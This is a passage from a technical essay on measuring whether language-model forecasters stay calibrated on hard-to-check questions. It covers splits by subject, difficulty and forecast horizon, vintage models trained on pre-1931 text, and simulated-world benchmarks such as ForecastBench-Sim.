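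The obstacle is partly a shortage of questions. In Nel's sample of 300, only sports, politics and entertainment have more than 30 questions each, and 30 are too few to distinguish a failed correction from noise. OpenForesight has enough, with about 52,000. An experimenter could label them by subject, keep related events on the same side of each split, and fit one correction with the test subject included and one with it left out. If the fitting questions all resolved before the test questions, the forecaster also couldn't learn about a major event from questions in one subject and use it to answer questions in another.

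## Splits by difficulty

A difficulty split fits the forecaster on easy questions and holds out the hard ones. This imitates unresolvable questions well if they are mostly harder than benchmark questions. A question about pandemic deaths over the next century is surely harder, partly because it asks about a distant future. The next section covers distance in time.

Some uncheckable questions are easy. Nobody can verify that someone in Rome sneezed on the day Julius Caesar died, yet any sensible forecaster would put the probability above 99%. And some hard questions resolve within days. *FutureX* (2025) describes a live benchmark whose questions all concern the coming week. Its hardest level includes predicting the value of the shares bought on one day through the Shanghai–Hong Kong Stock Connect, a trading link between two exchanges.

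A difficulty split tests whether the forecaster's confidence falls as far as its accuracy on harder questions. As with a change of subject, lower accuracy doesn't by itself mean worse calibration.

### How to measure difficulty

To argue that unresolvable questions resemble the hard group, an experimenter needs a measure of difficulty that works on both. Some common measures can't be used because calculating them requires knowing the answer.

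| Measure | What it uses | Available without the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating or school grade | People's judgment of the question | Yes |
| Number of reasoning steps | A worked solution | No |
| Item response theory | A record of who answered correctly | No |
| Crowd uncertainty | How close a market price or crowd forecast is to 50% | Yes, if enough people forecast the question |
| Disagreement among models | The spread of several models' forecasts | Yes |
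| FutureX levels | Answer format and past volatility | Format yes, volatility only if past values exist |

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared six human measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Llama-2-70b did worse on harder questions by every measure. However, the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so switching measures gives a quite different set of hard questions.

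*Item response theory* comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together, from the record of who got what right. In its simplest version, the chance that test-taker $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the test-taker's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

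Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied this model to six benchmarks, with more than 4,000 language models per benchmark as the test-takers. The difficulties it produced correlated weakly with human measures overall. Their rank correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 for school-level word problems but −0.08 for competition mathematics. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) suggests using item response theory on forecasting questions too, and expects this to require large datasets.

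Crowd uncertainty is the most natural measure of difficulty for forecasts. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) took 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life and sorted them by how far the price was from 50%. Ten models forecast the same events without seeing the prices. When prices were between 40% and 60%, seven of the ten models beat the market, and Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 30% lower (better) than the market's. When prices were below 10% or above 90%, all ten did worse than the market, and Claude's score was 69% higher than the market's.

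A relative score penalizes small errors more heavily on lopsided questions, so these results don't mean that models find the toss-ups easier. Suppose an event has a true chance of 5%, the market price implies 5% and a model forecasts 15%. The model's expected Brier score is 0.0575 against the market's 0.0475, which is 21% worse. The same 10-point error on a true toss-up makes the score only 4% worse (0.26 against 0.25). Leaked pages may also have contributed to Claude's lead on toss-ups, since the models used date-filtered web search. Lee and colleagues warn that their tiers show where models can compete with the market and aren't a pure measure of difficulty.

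A cheaper way to estimate difficulty than polling a crowd is to ask several models and measure how far apart their forecasts are. This can be done for any question, including one about an AI system's beliefs, but models can agree and all be wrong. In the replay environment FABench, Wang and colleagues found a question on which the published consensus had overestimated a film's opening box office. The models followed the consensus and treated the few dissenting forecasts as unlikely extremes, so a split based on disagreement would have classed the question as easy.

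FutureX assigns its levels before anyone knows the outcomes. Level 1 questions have one right answer among fewer than four options, such as whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum will go up or down on a given day. Level 2 questions have more options, and several can be right. Levels 3 and 4 are open-ended, with the more volatile quantities in Level 4. The overall score weights the four levels at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), the organisers still used these weights in March 2026.

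In the first published results, from summer 2025, models' scores fell from each difficulty level to the next, and *FutureX* takes this as strong support for the levels. But the scoring rule also changes with the level. A coin flip gets half of the two-option questions right, whereas a predicted number scores zero if it misses by at least one standard deviation of the past week's values. Scores would therefore fall somewhat even if the events were equally predictable. The mix of levels also changes every week, so *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) compares systems mainly within the same round.

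The larger problem for calibration is that the open-ended levels require an answer but no probability. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), which is about probability forecasts, leaves Levels 3 and 4 out of its main comparison for this reason.

### Outcomes must not decide which questions are hard

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 claims, and 70 come true, so it is perfectly calibrated. An experimenter with no measure of difficulty labels the 30 misses "hard" and the other 70 questions "easy". The forecaster now looks overconfident by 70 points on the hard questions, where its accuracy is zero, and underconfident by 30 points on the easy ones. Both errors come entirely from how the experimenter sorted the questions, and any forecaster who isn't certain of everything would show the same pattern.

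Wang and colleagues classified FABench's 287 questions by their Brier scores, averaged over eight models. On 76 of them (26%), the average was worse both with and without search than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Wang and colleagues used this classification to find research mistakes worth examining, which is reasonable, but a share of 26% isn't in itself evidence of a weakness. The calibrated forecaster in the example scores 0.09 on each hit and 0.49 on each miss, so it does worse than 0.25 on 30% of its questions. Measuring calibration on the 76 questions alone would make almost any forecaster look badly calibrated.

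Judging difficulty by other forecasters' results can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Suppose ten forecasters all give 70% to the same 100 events, and 70 of them happen. All ten forecasters miss the same 30, so item response theory would rate those 30 as the hardest, although nothing distinguished them beforehand. An eleventh forecaster who also said 70% would then look overconfident on them. This is less of a problem with exam questions because their answers don't depend on chance. A measure of difficulty for forecasting questions has to use information that existed before the outcome, such as an earlier market price or an expert's rating.

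### Learning from easy questions

If a model can learn to answer hard questions from easy examples, it might also learn from them to give reliable probabilities on hard questions. Two studies of this *easy-to-hard generalization* seem to contradict each other.

Hase and colleagues gave models either easy or hard examples and tested them on hard questions. In some experiments, they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In others, they trained the model, or a small classifier reading its internal state, on 160. They measured success by the *supervision gap recovered*:

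$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is a model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If a model gets 50% right with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples recover 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gap.

In the main experiments, easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave. Hase and colleagues think that the examples mostly draw out knowledge the model already has, which would explain why ten examples can be enough. Easy examples can work better than hard ones when the hard ones are mislabeled more often. This happened on science and mathematics questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

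Kordi and colleagues split each of their six benchmarks into ten equal bins by item response difficulty, trained models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Gains shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test bins widened, and sometimes a model did worse than it had without training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on the next few bins but poorly on the harder half. Training on hard questions also transferred weakly to easy ones. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse at the easy ones.

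The size of the difficulty gap partly explains why the two studies' results differ. Hase and colleagues typically compared roughly the easiest third of a dataset with the hardest third, or high-school questions with college questions. Kordi and colleagues could compare the easiest tenth with the hardest tenth. When Hase and colleagues widened their gap by replacing eighth-grade examples with third-grade ones, the share recovered on college questions fell from 74% to 57%. In both studies, wider gaps reduced transfer.

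Kordi and colleagues also blame human measures of difficulty for making transfer to hard questions look better than it should. If many questions that people find hard are easy for models, the "hard" group isn't very hard for a model. This is plausible for the six human measures, but Hase and colleagues got similar results with a seventh measure based on models' own errors, so it can't be the full explanation.

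Another likely reason is the difference in training. Hase and colleagues got their main results by putting examples in the prompt of a base model, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions and so had a lot to gain from seeing how to answer. Kordi and colleagues took models that had already learned this and retrained all their weights on a narrow band of questions, so there was less to gain and more existing ability to damage.

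Both studies measured accuracy but did not test whether the models' confidence stayed well calibrated on harder questions. A model can learn a great deal from easy examples and still be far too sure of its answers. Hase and colleagues add that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot answer reliably, however much effort they make, such as unsolved scientific problems.

### Confidence on easy and hard questions

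The cleanest evidence on calibration comes from Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They preregistered their main analyses and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems from a law-school admission test and mostly underconfident on easier science questions. Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another set, *LifeEval*, in which only the difficulty changes.

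A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability. The difficulty of a question is one minus the best success rate that any guess could achieve:

$$D = 1 - \max_k P\left(|Y - k| \le r \mid Y \ge a, s\right)$$

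Here $Y$ is the age at death, $k$ is the guess, $r$ is the allowed error in years, $a$ is the age already reached and $s$ is the person's sex. The selection trap can't arise, because both difficulty and accuracy come from the life tables and no individual death affects them. (The preregistered plan was to score each guess as simply right or wrong. Michael and colleagues disclose the change.)

On the hardest questions, which allow an error of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability of a correct answer was 9.6%. On the easiest, which allow an error of 20 years, the models were underconfident: their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, which makes confidence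 fall less than accuracy when a task gets harder.

The size of the effect varied widely between models. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of zero means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a slope of one means, roughly, that confidence does not change with difficulty. All eleven slopes were positive. Claude Haiku 3's was 0.996 and GPT-4o's was 0.604, but the five models trained to reason at length averaged 0.168. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.053, which amounts to a rise in overconfidence of about 4 points from the easiest questions to the hardest.

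The averages also show that a correction fitted on easy questions can make forecasts on hard ones worse. As a rough illustration, suppose every forecast equals its group's average. Raising the easy group's average from 80.5% to 92.0% means adding about 1.02 to the log-odds. The same addition raises the hardest group's average from 34.2% to 59%, further from the true 9.6%. Temperature scaling fitted on the easy group does better here, lowering 34.2% to 24%, because it pushes forecasts away from 50% in both directions. Both corrections fit the easy questions perfectly, so those questions give no basis for choosing between them.

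Difficulty is unusually easy to see in LifeEval, since one year is a narrower target than 20. Most questions give no such indication of how hard they are. On a graduate economics exam, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models' difficulty ratings identified the very hardest tasks but otherwise barely tracked how often the models succeeded. Adding a red herring did the most damage on problems the models had rated easy.

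There is little evidence from forecasting itself on whether calibration varies with difficulty. On FABench, GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058, about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance on 287 questions if its forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins. Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate, but its ECE was 0.110. Neither figure shows whether calibration was worse on the harder questions, and FABench is too small to test this, because dividing it into three tiers would raise the ECE expected by chance to about 0.10 in each tier. TimeSeek offers weak evidence of underconfidence on easy questions. When Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed by more than 20 points with a market that was nearly certain, it was more accurate than the market only 20% of the time. But Lee and colleagues don't report calibration by tier.

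Newer models aren't always overconfident when they can't know the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Fifty were "unknowable" to anyone who hadn't been in the right place, such as a question about the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On these, the stronger models usually reported 25% confidence, the rate expected from guessing, but were right more often than that, possibly because some options were more plausible than others.

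Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated of the 15 models, was also slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, but severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. A model could therefore appear underconfident on a held-out group of questions that it identifies as unanswerable, but would appear overconfident on a group of problems that it wrongly rates as solved.

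## Splits by time until the answer is known

Many questions are hard to check only because their answers won't be known for a long time. A horizon split imitates this difficulty with questions that resolve soon enough to check. It divides them by *forecast horizon*, the time between making a forecast and learning the answer. The experimenter fits the forecaster on questions that resolve within days or weeks, then scores it on questions that take months or years.

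Accuracy should fall with distance even for a perfect forecaster, because less is knowable. Suppose a candidate leads the polls by 3 points, and the lead drifts at random with a standard deviation of 1 point per week. Random drift grows with the square root of time, so $t$ weeks before the vote the leader's true chance of winning is

$$p(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A forecaster who states exactly this chance has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, and nobody can do better. The last column of the table is for a different forecaster, who learned from races four weeks away and says 93% at every distance.

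| Weeks before the vote | True chance that the leader wins | Best possible Brier score | Calibration error of always saying 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 0.06 | 0 points |
| 25 | 73% | 0.20 | 20 points |
| 100 | 62% | 0.24 | 31 points |

A Brier score can worsen from 0.06 to 0.24 as the horizon lengthens even if nothing is wrong with the forecaster. In Murphy's decomposition, a perfect forecaster loses resolution while the reliability term stays at zero. A horizon split therefore has to test whether calibration worsens too.

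The test also has to measure calibration separately for each length of time until the answer is known. The forecaster who always says 93% is underconfident one week before the vote, when the true chance is 99.9%, and overconfident more than 25 weeks before it, so the two errors partly cancel in an average. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar problem in general-purpose models that forecast series of numbers. Their calibration error at the worst horizon more than doubled from short tasks to long ones, and figures pooled over all horizons hid much of the variation.

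### One question at several dates, or several questions

A *within-question* comparison scores forecasts made on the same question at different dates. A *between-question* comparison contrasts scores on questions that resolved quickly with scores on questions that took a long time. The two comparisons can give opposite results.

Suppose forecasters give the home team a 50% chance the day before a match and 60% an hour before it, and the home team wins. They also give a 4% chance that a certain country will leave the United Nations within five years, lower it to 1% after four years, and the country stays. On each question, the later forecast has the better Brier score (0.16 against 0.25, and 0.0001 against 0.0016). But both forecasts about the United Nations score far better than both forecasts about the match. Someone who compared scores across the two questions would conclude that people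 forecast more accurately five years ahead than one day ahead.

Human forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older and less formal site for hobbyists. The forecasts covered yes-or-no questions and were made between one day and ten years before the answer was known. On both sites, later forecasts on the same question were generally more accurate than earlier ones.

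That pattern disappeared in comparisons between questions. On PredictionBook, the correlation between a question's length and its Brier score was −0.05, so longer questions had slightly better scores. On Metaculus it was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Pooling all forecasts regardless of question gave correlations of 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. All of these correlations are tiny, since even one of 0.05 accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in scores. People probably ask different sorts of questions about the distant future, some of them easy. niplav warns that the pattern could reverse at still longer distances, where questions may be of another kind and much less predictable.

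niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. Two types of curve fitted to the same pooled Metaculus forecasts gave 3.6 years and one day. One of those types, fitted to single questions and averaged, gave more than $10^{20}$ years. It would be a mistake to extend any such curve to a forecast about the next century.

The within-question comparison is usually better for a held-out split because it keeps the questions the same. An experimenter could randomly divide long-running questions into two halves and fit a recalibration on the last-week forecasts from the first half. The second half's last-week forecasts would be the control, and its year-ahead forecasts the held-out group. Any difference in calibration error between these groups would come from the time left until the answer is known. The recalibration has to be fitted and tested on different questions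 because a question's last-week and year-ahead forecasts share the same answer.

### Why the whole window has to pass

Suppose a forecaster is given 100 questions of the form "Will this happen within five years?" Each event has a 30% chance of happening in that time, and the risk is the same every year for events that haven't yet happened. The forecaster answers 30% to every question and is perfectly calibrated.

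After one year, about seven of the events have happened. Those seven questions resolve Yes, and no question can resolve No until the five years are up. An experimenter who grades only the resolved questions will find that 100% of the events the forecaster gave a 30% chance happened. The logical leakage described earlier therefore distorts this measure of calibration.

Sorting questions by how long each answer took can mislead even after all the answers are known. About 75 of the 100 questions are still open after four years. Around five of these resolve Yes in the last year and 70 resolve No, so only 7% of the claims in this "long-horizon" group come true, and the forecaster's probabilities look much too high. The Brier score is about 0.12 in this group and 0.49 on the questions that resolved early, which makes forecasts look more accurate at longer horizons.

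An experimenter can avoid both errors by grouping questions by the deadline stated when the forecast was made, waiting until that deadline has passed, and keeping questions that resolved early in their group. niplav instead measured each question's length up to when it actually resolved. This may partly explain why forecasts on longer questions did better on PredictionBook, because questions about events that never happen stay open until the deadline, and such events are often easy to call unlikely.

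### What happens to forecasts at longer distances

Prophet Arena, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, collects forecasts at several scheduled times before each event resolves. The models' forecasts and Kalshi's market prices generally became more accurate as the event approached. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market far in advance, but the market overtook them near the end. Yang and colleagues attribute this to models being good at combining broad background knowledge when there is little news, and to traders reacting faster once news arrives.

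They warn against comparing raw Brier scores across lead times, since an event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost certain hours before it resolves. They use the market price at the time of each forecast as a rough measure of how predictable the event was. They also exclude forecasts from the last three hours, which mostly test access to live information, since traders can sometimes keep betting during a match.

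The models' early lead is less impressive because their prompts included the current market prices, so they only had to improve on a number they already had. Lee and colleagues also found that models do best against the market when prices are near 50%, which is more likely when events are far off. And 76% of the events were sports, where even an early forecast is made much closer to the outcome than a forecast about the next century would be. Yang and colleagues' main calibration figures pool all lead times, so they don't show whether the models' calibration got worse at longer lead times.

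A second forecaster on the same questions can show how much of a fall in accuracy was unavoidable. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) compared language models with Forma, a model built to forecast company accounts. The best language model, Opus 4.8, explained 32.5% of the variation in outcomes one step ahead and 7.8% twenty steps ahead, while Forma explained 38.0% and 23.7%. Forma's fall of about 14 points could reflect a less predictable future, but Opus 4.8 fell by about 25 points, and at least the extra 10 must have another cause.

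The language models gave only single numbers, so nobody can compute their calibration. Forma gave full probability distributions. It lost accuracy with distance but did not become overconfident, since its intervals were not too narrow at any distance. They were mostly too wide, and its 50% intervals contained 72.6% of the outcomes.

Other specialised forecasters vary in how their calibration changes with the forecast horizon. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts patients' future health step by step, using its own earlier predictions. Its calibration error generally grew with each step, though not dramatically. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) found the opposite for one method, which was clearly miscalibrated for US inflation one month ahead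 but showed no clear evidence of miscalibration at longer horizons. That method used inflation data from further back than usual, which also made it more accurate at long horizons. Its one-month forecasts were too cautious, with outcomes falling too often in the middle of the predicted range. Calibration therefore doesn't have to get worse at longer horizons if the forecaster widens its uncertainty by the right amount.

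There is less evidence for language models. *LEAP* (2026) compares a method that weighs pieces of evidence separately with a baseline that makes each forecast in a single step. The baseline puts too much probability on one option and is sharply overconfident when that option is wrong. The more cautious method's advantage grew on all four reported measures as the horizon lengthened. We would expect this if the baseline's confidence fell too little at longer horizons, but comparing the two methods doesn't show how either one's calibration changed. In simulated worlds, long-horizon forecasts can be checked immediately. Scores also got worse at longer horizons in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), and more capable models did worse than weaker ones at the longest horizon in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026).

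### Which ForecastBench questions have resolved

ForecastBench has a good built-in horizon split. Each dataset question asks for eight forecasts of the same data series, made on the same day, that differ only in their target dates, which are 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years away (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Each question is about the value on a fixed date, so it can't resolve early.

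The drawback is that long-horizon answers take years to arrive. The first round took place in mid-2024, so its three-year answers arrive in mid-2027 and its ten-year answers in mid-2034. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, will have been obsolete for years when anyone can grade the five-year forecasts. The original comparison with people covered only the four horizons up to 180 days. On dataset questions, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.118 over those horizons together, against 0.138 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

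New systems get their first rankings from even shorter horizons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a system typically joins the preliminary leaderboard about ten days after submission, when only its 7-day forecasts have come due. It joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, when its 30-day forecasts have also come due. The institute's July 2026 announcement of parity gives no scores by horizon.

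In the 2024 design, unresolved market questions, including distant ones, get provisional scores that treat the previous day's crowd forecast as the answer. Karger and colleagues defend this by arguing that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as resolution approaches. That helps little when resolution is decades away, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that some market questions have dates as late as 31 December 2050. On such a question, the score measures agreement with the current crowd. A system that copies a crowd forecast of 30% gets a perfect score of 0, but the same forecast would have an expected score of 0.21 against the actual outcome, even if the true probability were 30%.

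Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that these skew towards the shortest horizons and towards dataset questions, where abundant past data favours AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the longer-range questions, which call for more judgment, are still pending. The company employs the superforecasters, so it has a stake here too, but the benchmark's timetable supports its objection about horizons.

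The Forecasting Research Institute's reply mainly concerns question type. The overall score weights market and dataset questions equally, however many of each have resolved. The institute argues that market questions, on which Cassi AI's system now leads, often require judgment about new, one-off events. It also reports that early rankings on the preliminary leaderboard tend to persist as more questions resolve. Good Judgment responds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are effectively dataset questions. It calls for a new contest over a range of time horizons.

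Equal weighting deals fairly well with the complaint about dataset questions, but not with the complaint about distance. Most long-range human forecasts haven't been graded either, so the missing evidence doesn't favour humans. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could grade 38 of their near-term questions. The superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so this record gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts about the rest of the century.

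### Models trained only on old text

A *vintage model* is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen historical date. If that text ends in 1930, the next nine decades are already on record and nearly every forecast's deadline has passed, so an experimenter can test forecasts made decades ahead without waiting.

Talkie, the model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases up to the end of 1930. To see how well it anticipated later history, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured their *surprisal*. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what comes before, and multiplying these gives the probability $P$ of the whole description. Surprisal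 is then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

Dividing by length makes long and short descriptions comparable. For a 100-byte description (roughly 100 letters and spaces), an increase from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte makes the text about a million times less probable.

Average surprisal rose for events after 1930. The rise was strongest for the 1950s and 1960s, and then the curve levelled off.

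Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. The model's surprisal at the event descriptions began to rise around the 1913 cutoff and stayed higher. A modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no rise on the same events, so the later descriptions aren't harder for every model to predict.

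However, surprisal is not a forecast, so its calibration can't be checked. A description of the Moon landing could be improbable because the model assigns space travel a low probability, or because nobody before 1931 had written the name NASA. In Luo and colleagues' test, the scored text also includes the year of the event, and a date like 1969 is unusual in old books. The plateau is ambiguous too. Events of the 2000s may have been no harder to foresee from 1930 than events of the 1960s, or the model may have lost all useful foresight by the time the plateau began.

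A more fundamental problem is that both lists contain only events that happened, and checking calibration also requires claims that turned out false. One could give a vintage model pairs of sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as a Democratic or a Republican victory in the 1932 US presidential election. The model's probability for one sentence, divided by the sum of its probabilities for both, would be a crude forecast. An experimenter could grade hundreds of these forecasts, grouped by decade. The people writing the pairs would still know how history went, which could bias their choice of questions.

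A model that does well on sentence probabilities may still do badly when it has to answer in its own words. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions set in the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Among open models scored by the probability they gave to the right answer, Talkie came first, slightly ahead of much larger modern models. When models had to write their own answers, vintage models could not compete with commercial ones.

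Later text also gets into old corpora. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, yet an earlier version of Talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and the current one has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Typical causes are wrong dates in library catalogues and modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the catalogue dated by their first volume, so later volumes of a journal that started before 1913 could pass the filter. These leaks lower the surprisal of later events, so they make a model's foresight seem to fade more slowly than it does.

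Luo and colleagues also asked vintage models directly about events after their cutoffs, and at most 0.1% of the answers gave both the right year and correct details. This is only weak evidence that TypewriterLM's training data contained no later text, because its best version gave both for just 6.2% of events *before* the cutoff. A model that recalls so little of the text it was certainly trained on could have been trained on a good deal of later text without this test revealing it.

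Levine and colleagues estimate that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages is only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or about 70% after simple cleaning. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. Partly for reasons like these, vintage models are still weak. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Talkie gets 49.8% right, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. How quickly Talkie's forecasts worsen over the decades may therefore be a poor guide to how far ahead a 2026 model can give reliable probabilities.

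## Simulated worlds in which every answer can be revealed

Nobody can observe how many people would have died in a real epidemic without a mask mandate, or whether the actual death toll was typical or lucky. In a simulated epidemic, the experimenter can save the state on the day of the mandate, run the rest of the epidemic 1,000 times with the mandate and 1,000 times without it, and compare the death tolls.

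A simulator therefore gives answers to kinds of question that nobody can check in the real world. The experimenter can collect forecasts before revealing those answers, so the kind of question can serve as the proxy shift. As early as 2017, the US intelligence research agency IARPA proposed scoring counterfactual forecasts this way, with people reading reports of computer-played games of *Civilization*.

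### From a saved game to a score

The Forecasting Research Institute has built such a test for language models, called *ForecastBench-Sim*. The first version, from June 2026, used only Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, and resolved each question by continuing the game once. The current version replays each game many times and adds two other simulators.

1. Five civilizations, all controlled by the game's own AI, play to turn 60 and the experimenters save the game. They did this for eight games.
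2. A program turns the saved game into a report of about 300 lines. It lists each civilization's cities, treasury, technologies and armies, now and at every fifth turn before, along with wars, treaties and other events. It contains no map.
3. The experimenters reload the saved game 1,000 times, each time with new random numbers, and let it run to turn 210.
4. The models read the report and answer questions about turns 90, 120, 150, 180 and 210. One question is whether the Latvians will have discovered University by turn 90. Other questions ask for a number, such as how many cities a civilization will have, and the models answer with five percentiles.
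5. For a yes-or-no question, the true probability $q$ is the share of the 1,000 replays in which the event happened. For a number, the truth is the whole spread of values across the replays.

Knowing $q$ makes the scoring much more precise. If a model forecasts $f$, its expected Brier score over the replays is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term is the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition, which no forecaster can avoid. Subtracting it leaves the *excess Brier score*, $(f-q)^2$. Suppose the true probability is 30% and the model says 40%. Scored on a single outcome, the model gets 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, but its excess score is 0.01 either way. Distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 40% takes about 80 similar questions with real outcomes, but only one question if the simulation is replayed 1,000 times.

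Numerical forecasts get a *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which in effect turns the forecast into a yes-or-no forecast at every possible threshold and adds up the Brier scores:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual value. Lower scores are better. The benchmark approximates the score from the five percentiles and divides it by a fixed scale, so that scores for cities and technologies can be averaged together.

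The true probabilities depend on everything in the saved game, but the models are given only the report, so even a perfect reader of the report might have some excess error. The models are unlikely to have simply misread the reports, because nine models in the June version made almost no mistakes on questions whose answers were in the text.

### Results by model and horizon

The current version tested 24 models in all three simulators. Micropolis, the open-source release of the original SimCity, runs 15 cities without a mayor and produces rare disasters such as nuclear meltdowns. Starsim simulates an epidemic among 5,000 people. The table shows six of the models, and lower numbers are better in every column.

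| Model | Micropolis, yes/no | Freeciv, yes/no | Freeciv numbers, turn 90 | Freeciv numbers, turn 210 | Starsim with vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 0.052 | 0.166 | 0.389 | 1.079 | 0.509 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.045 | 0.153 | 0.375 | 1.053 | 0.329 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.272 | 0.830 | 0.178 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.045 | 0.130 | 0.292 | 0.861 | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.046 | 0.108 | 0.296 | 0.819 | 0.768 |
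| Llama 4 Scout | 0.076 | 0.193 | 0.573 | 1.429 | 1.013 |
| Simple baseline | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.308 | 2.864 |

(The yes/no columns give excess Brier scores for events with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. The Freeciv number columns give the full scaled CRPS and the Starsim column the excess.)

For yes-or-no questions, the baseline is how often the same event happened in the other games or cities. For numerical questions, it is the current value plus the typical change in the other games. In Starsim, the baseline does not account for the vaccine. In Freeciv, it has an unfair advantage because it uses replays of other games that the models never saw. Still, no model came close to it, although a model that had learned how Freeciv games usually develop should have.

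More capable models generally did better. A score combining all three simulators had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. The experimenters ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the results may understate what the models can do. In a check on 200 Freeciv questions, a higher setting improved the forecasts of five of seven models, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

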